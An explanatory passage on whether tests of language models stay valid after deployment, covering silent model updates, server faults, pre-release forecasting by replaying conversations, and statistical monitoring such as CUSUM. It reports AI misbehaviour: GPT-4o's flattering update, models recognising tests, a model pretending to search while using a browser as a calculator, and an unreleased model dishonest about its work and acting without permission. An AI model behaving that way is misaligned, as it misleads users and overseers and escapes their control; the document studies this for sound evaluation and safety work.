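The 84% and 51% come from a revised paper, which added randomly chosen composites. About 95% of the composites in the range have a factor below 30, and the March version could spot some of the easy ones, such as 16,450, which is even. It therefore had some skill that the harder test did not show. But most of the drop came from how the June version responded to the prompt. Chen and colleagues had asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote four. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

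The programming problems show why a deployer still has to care about behaviour. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4's code had improved, but a product that ran it directly would have stopped working. An average score can also hide how many answers have changed. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different.

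Some early evidence showed smaller changes. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts of less than 5%. Their own study compared versions with different dated names, so it shows that replacing a version can void a result, but not that either version itself changed. A deployer pinned to the March version would have avoided the change for a while, although OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

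### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew changed the model's weights but not its name. It combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

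Before the release, the company relied on four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it.
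- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the formal tests that could have delayed OpenAI's update measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update scored well but made testers uneasy. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

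OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so a deployer that retested only after announced changes would have had no reason to test this one. The company has since promised to announce small updates too. An earlier finding about the model's sycophancy would have been wrong within a day, though a finding about its mathematical ability might still have held. OpenAI published no figure for how much more often the new version flattered people, so the case does not show how large the error would have been.

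### Faults in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025 although nobody had retrained them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the software and hardware that run the models.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
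| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| An update exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | 25 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The model sometimes passed over the most likely next word |

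The routing fault stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-ups tended to go to the same server. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two hospitals using the same pinned model could therefore have received answers of different quality because they bought access from different companies.

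Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, but we can calculate the most the routing fault could have lowered a product's accuracy. If a product normally answered 95% of questions correctly and every misrouted question got a wrong answer, its accuracy would have been 94.2% in early August and 79.8% in the worst hour. Few deployers would withdraw a product over the smaller drop, but the larger one would void most validations, at least for that hour.

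Anthropic took a month to fix the first fault. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores based only on the final result can look normal. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, did not add Opus 3 until 12 September, more than two weeks after the compiler bug appeared.

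Anthropic responded by promising more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems customers use, but it still missed the three product changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The lower reasoning setting lasted from 4 March to 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and the limit on answer length lasted four days. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that many employees used different builds from customers, that the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions left idle for some time, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop.

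One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had begun to edit code before studying it properly, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account closely matches the symptoms she described but does not confirm everything in her report. A deployer with good logs can evidently notice a change that the developer's tests don't catch.

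### A gate for updates, tried on 25 prompts

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a more formal version of the regression tests the hospital would run before adopting a new model. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. Staff then group test prompts by type of risk, run each prompt several times and score every group separately. A "compatibility gate" holds back the update for review if any group misses its threshold. For a tool that writes database software, the contract might require 95% of the programs to pass their tests, all structured data to have the right format, and no program to fail a security check. A single security failure would then hold back the update, even if the average score were high.

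The researchers tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts about passwords, data checks and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand on Claude's website and ran each three to five times. Database and password functions stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output did not. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data.

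Most of these comparisons are between different models, some small and some large, so they provide little evidence of whether one model changes over time. Only one result is relevant to that question. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5's results were stable. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. Chance is at least as plausible, because a model that fails a task one time in five will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. The website also does not show the exact version in use, and the researchers admit they chose their thresholds by intuition.

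The study is best read as showing that a small team can build such a gate. A gate can stop an update only if the deployer decides when to switch versions. If the developer changes a hosted model without notice, users are already getting the new answers by the time the deployer runs its tests.

### Larger studies of models under one name

In the largest study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider offers it). They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, rather than judging its answers. A lasting shift in these probabilities means something about the service has changed. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

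If changes occurred at random at that rate, 58% of endpoints would change at least once in a year. The true share is probably lower, because some endpoints changed repeatedly. Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks, which hosts models trained by other companies, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. The 19 OpenAI endpoints monitored had no changes in a combined 6.9 years. That is good evidence of stability, though a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could still produce that result.

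Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company that hosts such a model can still compress it, change the software or add a hidden prompt, so these models may be less stable than users might expect. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about the changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

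The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it does not show whether the answers got better or worse. At least one of the changes it detected was probably superficial. The method can also miss changes, because the researchers set a high threshold and a change in average reply length might not affect the first word. The figure of 0.86 is therefore a rate of detectable changes, and the rate of changes that would matter to a hospital could be much lower.

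A study of moral judgments shows what can happen to answers under a fixed name. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same dilemmas in June and August. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it allows "minor differences" from the systems that route requests, screen them for safety and select words. Huang found that:

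- the influence of the order in which the options appeared fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091 on a scale where 1 is the maximum
- the difference between answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" stayed at exactly 0.273
- at the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August
- the model began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care

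An auditor who had measured only the second of these would have reported no change. Huang could not identify the cause and found no notice from Anthropic. The estimate for the order effect is imprecise, but two larger comparisons showed drops of 41% to 48%.

Huang also provides some of the best evidence that fixed versions can be stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answers to 98.8% of identical prompts sent two weeks apart, and Haiku 4.5 did so for 97.5% after four weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% of its answers within two weeks, but its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved, so the individual answers varied by chance and the model as a whole had not drifted.

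A model name offers less protection if the developer can redirect it to a newer version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 through the API in mid-August and early October 2025. GPT-5's balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed, while GPT-4o behaved much as before. Another team ran the August tests, so a difference in method could explain part of the reversal, although GPT-4o's stability makes this less likely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that OpenAI can redirect the model name used in both tests to updated versions.

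Replacements can also make a model safer. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) was testing whether models would try to persuade people to do harmful things. In categories such as physical violence, the final version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than an earlier one. The paper attributes the drop partly to its own research. An audit that failed the earlier version would have become outdated, as would an audit that passed GPT-4o before it began to flatter people.

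Changes also affect specialist work. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked four GPT models on a materials science task for 18 months and found that performance varied by 9% to 43%. Some of this variation may be noise, because they also found that models give inconsistent numerical answers to a repeated question.

A company can't be relied on to declare changes it did not authorise. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, answered users of the social network X while running on an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

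### How often results lapse, and how far

A deployer that uses a general model name should expect its results to lapse several times a year, judging by GPT-4o, which had five major updates in about a year. With a pinned version from the company that trained the model, results can hold for months, but a fault or a new safety filter can disrupt them without notice. Nobody has published a reliable yearly rate for these disruptions. For open-weight models on other companies' servers, the best estimate is about one detectable change a year, but how much such a change affects the answers is unknown.

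These cases probably make models look less stable than they are, since companies often publish long accounts of failures but seldom write about periods without problems. They also suggest that some results stay valid longer than others. The largest changes were in format, refusals, tone and how much a model reasoned before answering, while GPT-4's medical knowledge changed much less. This fits the distinction between behaviour and capability, because fine-tuning and product settings mostly affect behaviour. The hospital could therefore rely on a test of its assistant's medical knowledge for longer than on a test of whether the assistant tells patients to seek urgent care.

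This supports one-time validation for narrow questions about what a pinned model knows. For questions about how a model responds, it is evidence against relying only on declared changes. OpenAI did not announce the flattering update in advance, and Anthropic did not know about its own faults. A yearly audit would probably have missed them too.

Better data could settle how often such retests are worth running. Kaplan reviews earlier studies of drift in deployed models and finds that none states the smallest change it could have detected. A stronger study would test several dozen pinned versions for at least a year on tasks taken from real products, and would define in advance how large a change matters. Testers would run every round twice on the same day to measure how much the answers vary by chance. For open-weight models, they could also run the same questions on their own frozen copy.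 If only the hosted model's answers changed, the host would be responsible for the change.

Testers would need about 1,000 questions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%. Developers would also have to share dated records of every change to their models, servers and filters, even if only with an auditor. Researchers could then count how many changes had no effect on the answers. No published study provides this figure, which is the one most needed to judge between one-time and continual validation.

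## Do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

Even if the hospital pins its model, so that neither the weights nor the servers ever change, its test result can still mislead. Patients may ask questions that the testers did not, and the model may answer a question well once but badly on other tries. It may also respond differently when a situation looks like a test. These problems exist on the day of release, so repeating the same test every month would not remove them.

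### Hard questions and invented questions

Many safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real messages that drew bad answers from earlier models. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 29.4% of the set's prompts about harassment. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations the rate was about 0.07%, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The test rate was about 400 times as high, so it would have been a poor forecast of the rate in use.

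Hard prompts could still be useful if a worse score on them meant worse behaviour in use, but the two are only loosely related. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 gave any unsafe answers to the prompts about extremism. In use, however, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. Such content was still rare, but about 18 times as common as before.

Invented questions can also miss the variety of ways people ask things. *RealityTest*, by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, examined whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The AI Security Institute reports that real people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones, even among those who asked directly. In a dating scenario, people seldom asked outright, presumably because a human match might take offence.

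Test messages that an engineer invents for the hospital may differ from the ones patients send. The engineer would probably write "Should I stop taking these tablets?" as a whole message, while a patient might ask it partway through a complaint about parking. The hospital's plan to test on old messages avoids this problem, as long as patients keep writing about the same things.

### Right once or right every time

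In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests how consistently models answer easy questions. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

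Part of this drop is expected, since 16 answers give a model 16 chances to fail. When the five models had to answer only one question correctly four times, they still did so for 94% to 98% of questions. Most of the drop came from requiring correct answers to all four versions. Among the twelve best models, failing one version was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, so passing one version is also weak evidence about the next. For models this good, an auditor limited to 1,000 runs would probably learn more from 1,000 different messages than from 250 messages repeated four times.

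A single run over many messages gives a fair estimate of the average error rate, but it doesn't show whether the same messages would fail each time. If the assistant always fails on the same 3% of messages, the hospital can look for what they have in common and send such messages straight to a nurse. It can't do this if every message has a 3% chance of a bad draft. Kelly and colleagues found both patterns across the 18 models. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

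The scores themselves do not transfer to the hospital. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so ordinary questions should be easier. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, but the hospital's assistant reads text. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each set correctly 90.8% of the time.

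Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort, which deployers may do to save money. The hospital, like any deployer, should therefore test the model at the reasoning effort it will use.

### When a situation looks like a test

Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of a manufacturer rigging a test. Software in the company's cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model can behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

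Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. Auditors can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, although being able to recognise a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

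A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Testers have little reason to expect better behaviour in use from a model that deceives them even though it could have recognised the test, but if the model behaves well, they still have to find out whether it would do the same with a customer.

Transluce studied a related problem in August 2026: whether models adapt to the person who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues made up 280 user profiles, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They supplied each identity through Claude Code, which normally shows the model the user's email address. Claude then did four tasks that had nothing to do with the user:

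- choose what to do in an ethical dilemma, and state how confident it was that it would really act that way
- estimate its chance of solving a hard problem
- grade another answer out of ten
- respond to requests that might or might not be harmful

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, its estimated chance of solving problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points harsher. It did not refuse their requests any less often.

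The shifts were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence in its choices fell by 5.0 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Compared with an ordinary user's borderline requests, Claude treated Askell's as suspicious 7.3 points less often and treated the linguist Emily Bender's as suspicious 14 points more often. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from several companies, reported confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users for 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

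Reading a model's chain of thought used to reveal some of this. GLM-4.6's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 64% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5's did in 30%. For the latest GPT and Claude models the figure was below 3%, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

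Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, and shifts of one or two points would not invalidate most audits. The finding matters little for the hospital, since few of its patients are well-known AI researchers. It matters more for an audit of a developer, where the model may recognise the testers. They can run the same test under ordinary names and compare the results. This would show whether the testers' identity affects the model's behaviour, but not whether other features of the test do.

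### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Tests built from past conversations address two of these problems at once, because real messages are typical of use and do not look like tests. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried the idea on four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4:

1. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
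2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. The share of bad replies served as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

The hospital would do the first three steps on a small scale by rerunning old patient messages on a new version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

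The forecasts were often close. Across 60 comparisons, they correlated with the later rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replaying predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

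The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

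Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one takes much less work than replaying, and this forecast proved hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, replaying came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate on average. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

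The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and these did not beat either rival method by more than chance could explain. After the release they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the real rates. These clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but the advantage shrank when they later corrected a mistake that had understated that method's performance. The team discloses all this, which makes the study more credible but also shows that its result is modest. Replaying conversations seems to predict behaviour better than hard prompts do, but it has not yet been shown to beat assuming no change.

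The ChatGPT data left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the accuracy figures may not hold for a product like the hospital's. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing one. Testers would still have to search for such failures with prompts designed to cause them.

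### What outside auditors can replay

An outside auditor usually has no access to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's private records.

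The public conversations were two to three years old but still predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. That is encouraging for the hospital, because it suggests that old messages lose their value slowly. Williams and colleagues found that recent private data gave more accurate predictions, which were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

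For failures linked to AI agents, such as falsely reporting that a task is complete, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Developers can go beyond short chats, as OpenAI did when it replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, using another model to imitate the tools. A judge model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that its forecasts for a new model were right.

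### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Imperfect tests can still lead a developer to cancel a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

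This is good evidence for testing before release, because the tests led the company to give up a more capable product that was days or weeks from launch. The episode can't show how accurate the tests were, since no customer used the model and there is no behaviour in use to compare with the results. The same is true of every model that a developer holds back, so studies of forecasts can cover only the models that passed.

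The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, did reach customers. Before its release, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could now check that forecast against real use.

Testing a model can itself be dangerous, even before release. Heath (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI says in its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra that it has since added an alignment test that a model like Astra must pass before employees may use it.

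### Forecasts that anyone can check

Developers could largely settle whether tests predict behaviour in use by publishing forecasts before each release and the real rates a few months later. An auditor would need to keep a dated copy of the forecasts and check the later count, because only the developer can see the conversations. Every forecast should be compared with the assumption that rates will not change. The record should also cover many releases from several companies, since 20 categories for one model are too few to separate skill from luck.

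A forecast should also include how large an error would have changed the decision to release the model. That error would be smaller for advice about self-harm than for a fault that wastes a user's time. Even a long record of accurate forecasts would provide little evidence about failures too rare to count.

Before the hospital adopts a new version, its clinicians could write down how many of the next 500 drafts they expect to be seriously wrong, and then judge those drafts. If they expected five and found fifteen, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. They would then need to find out which messages their test set had left out before using that set to approve another version.

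## Can monitoring after release detect what matters?

If the clinicians expect five bad drafts in 500 and find eight, they can't be sure the assistant has got worse, because an unchanged assistant would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. Telling a real decline from an unlucky sample is the main statistical problem in monitoring, and for rare failures the hospital may never receive enough messages to do it.

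### The monitoring loop, step by step

Monitoring repeats the same steps for as long as a product is in use. In the hospital they might be:

1. Log: the software stores each patient's message, the records it retrieved, the draft, the reply the nurse sent, and the versions of the model and prompt.
2. Sample: each month it picks 100 drafts at random. Nurses can add drafts that looked odd, but the hospital has to leave those out when it estimates the error rate.
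3. Score: clinicians, or a second language model, mark each draft against written criteria.
4. Compare: an analyst sets the result beside a baseline, such as the results from the assistant's two weeks in silent mode.
5. Raise an alarm: the software alerts a named person if the difference exceeds a limit that the hospital chose in advance.
6. Investigate: staff find out whether the cause is chance, damaged data, a change in what patients ask or a change in the assistant.
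7. Act: they repair the fault, return to an earlier version, or have nurses answer without drafts.

Small scoring decisions can change the result. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, repeatedly asked a Gemini model to classify the same borrower, whose correct category was medium risk. Some replies to one version of the question began with "High risk" but gave the correct category a few lines later. A scorer who counted only the first answer would record errors, while one who read to the end would mark every reply correct.

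Investigation can be slow because the same alarm may have different causes. Leest and colleagues describe a website that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, which sets off an alarm. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in more older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed young people's habits, they need to retrain the model. If somebody has changed the format of the logs, they need to repair the data. The engineers cannot tell which explanation is right from the visit counts alone, so they also need campaign dates, error logs and news about competitors.

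### Measuring the distance between two periods

An analyst can compare two periods by sorting replies into categories and measuring how far the proportions have moved. A common measure is the total variation distance:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of replies in category *i* in the baseline period, *q*ᵢ is the share in the new period, and Σᵢ adds up the differences over all categories. The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two periods have no category in common.

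Suppose nurses sent 20% of the drafts unchanged in January, edited 50% and discarded 30%. In June the figures are 15%, 45% and 40%. The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.10, which means a tenth of the drafts would have to change category to turn January's proportions into June's.

Whether a distance of 0.10 is large depends on the sample size. Two random samples of 100 drafts from an unchanged assistant would differ by about 0.08 on average, so 0.10 would be weak evidence of a change. With 2,000 drafts in each sample, chance would produce a distance of only about 0.02, and 0.10 would be clear evidence of a change.

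The distance does not show whether the change is good or bad. Nurses may discard more drafts because the drafts are worse, or because the nurses have become more careful. The distance also treats all categories alike. If one draft in 10,000 changed from harmless to fatal, the distance would rise by only 0.0001. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest also giving each kind of reply a harm score and tracking the average, which works if the hospital can agree on the scores and if the sample includes the fatal draft.

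### How many cases it takes to notice a rise in failures

A simpler approach is to count failures. To compare the failure rates in two periods, the hospital needs roughly this many scored cases in each:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the old failure rate and *p*₁ is the new one. The number 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

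| Rise in the failure rate | Scored cases in each period | Clinicians' time per period, at 25 drafts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 17 hours |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 92 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 940 hours |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 9,400 hours |

The failure rate doubles in every row, but detecting the doubling takes about ten times as many cases each time the starting rate drops tenfold. The hospital receives about 9,000 messages a month, so it would need 26 months to collect 235,000 and another 26 for the second period. Even if clinicians read every draft, they would need more than four years to detect the change in the last row.

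The hospital's monthly sample is also too small to reliably detect the change in the second row. The hospital acts if more than three drafts in 100 are seriously wrong. If the true rate rose from 1% to 2%, a monthly sample would exceed that limit only about 14% of the time, so the hospital would take seven months on average to detect the change. The sample would almost certainly catch a much larger increase, such as a rise to 10%, in the first month.

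### Frequent tests and false alarms

Testing more often also leads to more false alarms. If the hospital runs a test every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, assuming the tests are independent. Stricter tests, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each, would lower the yearly chance to about 5%, but each would need more than twice as many cases to detect the same rise.

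Sequential methods are a better solution because they combine the evidence from every week instead of starting again each time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends them for language models in use. The analyst calculates a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold, which the analyst sets according to how many false alarms are tolerable. One of the best-known methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

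*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ), starting from *S*₀ = 0

Raise an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*.

- *t* is the number of the latest case, and *S*ₜ is the running total after that case.
- *x*ₜ is the evidence from case *t*. It equals ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the case is a failure and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it is not.
- *p*₀ is the acceptable failure rate, *p*₁ is the higher rate that the hospital wants to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm.
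- *h* is the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.
- "max(0, …)" resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline.

With *p*₀ at 1% and *p*₁ at 2%, each seriously wrong draft adds about 0.69 to the total, and each acceptable draft subtracts about 0.01, so about 68 acceptable drafts cancel one seriously wrong one. If the threshold is 4, six seriously wrong drafts close together set off the alarm.

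As long as the true rate stays at 1%, a false alarm will occur about once in every 20,000 drafts. If the rate doubles, the alarm will sound after a little over 800 drafts on average, and if it jumps to 5%, the alarm will sound after fewer than 200. If clinicians judged 100 drafts a week, which would take four hours, they would notice a doubling in about eight weeks. Their chance of a false alarm in any one year would be about 20%, compared with 93% for the separate weekly tests.

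These figures assume that the hospital knows its baseline, but it may not. If clinicians found five bad drafts among the 500 from the silent trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Xie points out that this is often untrue of language models, because people adapt their questions to earlier answers and the sources a model searches keep changing. A hospital that used CUSUM would need to check its threshold against a period of its own records.

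### Calibrating a test for drift

A study that reports no drift is of little use unless readers know how much drift it could have missed. In October 2026, Kaplan described a test for this. Laboratories check a scale by weighing the same object twice and then an object of known mass, and Kaplan applied the same idea to language models.

The test measures a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies. Thirty questions test for self-interest, for instance whether the model turns down computing resources its task does not require. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests. A second model labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points.

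To measure noise, Kaplan had every version of a model answer all the questions twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers had to be due to chance, because the same model wrote both. On the self-interest questions, the difference was typically about three points. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Randomness in the models' answers caused most of the noise, and the judging model contributed only 2% to 16%, so adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better judge.

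Kaplan calibrated the test by fine-tuning two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions to cause drift of known strength. In each training set, a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful and the rest were correct. Kaplan compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change a model. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

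Qwen can reason before it answers, and this made a large difference on the self-interest questions:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test could detect a drift of about three points in self-interest 80% of the time. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the answers varied more and the smallest drift it could detect that often was 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a model could become noticeably more willing to help with them before the test detected the change.

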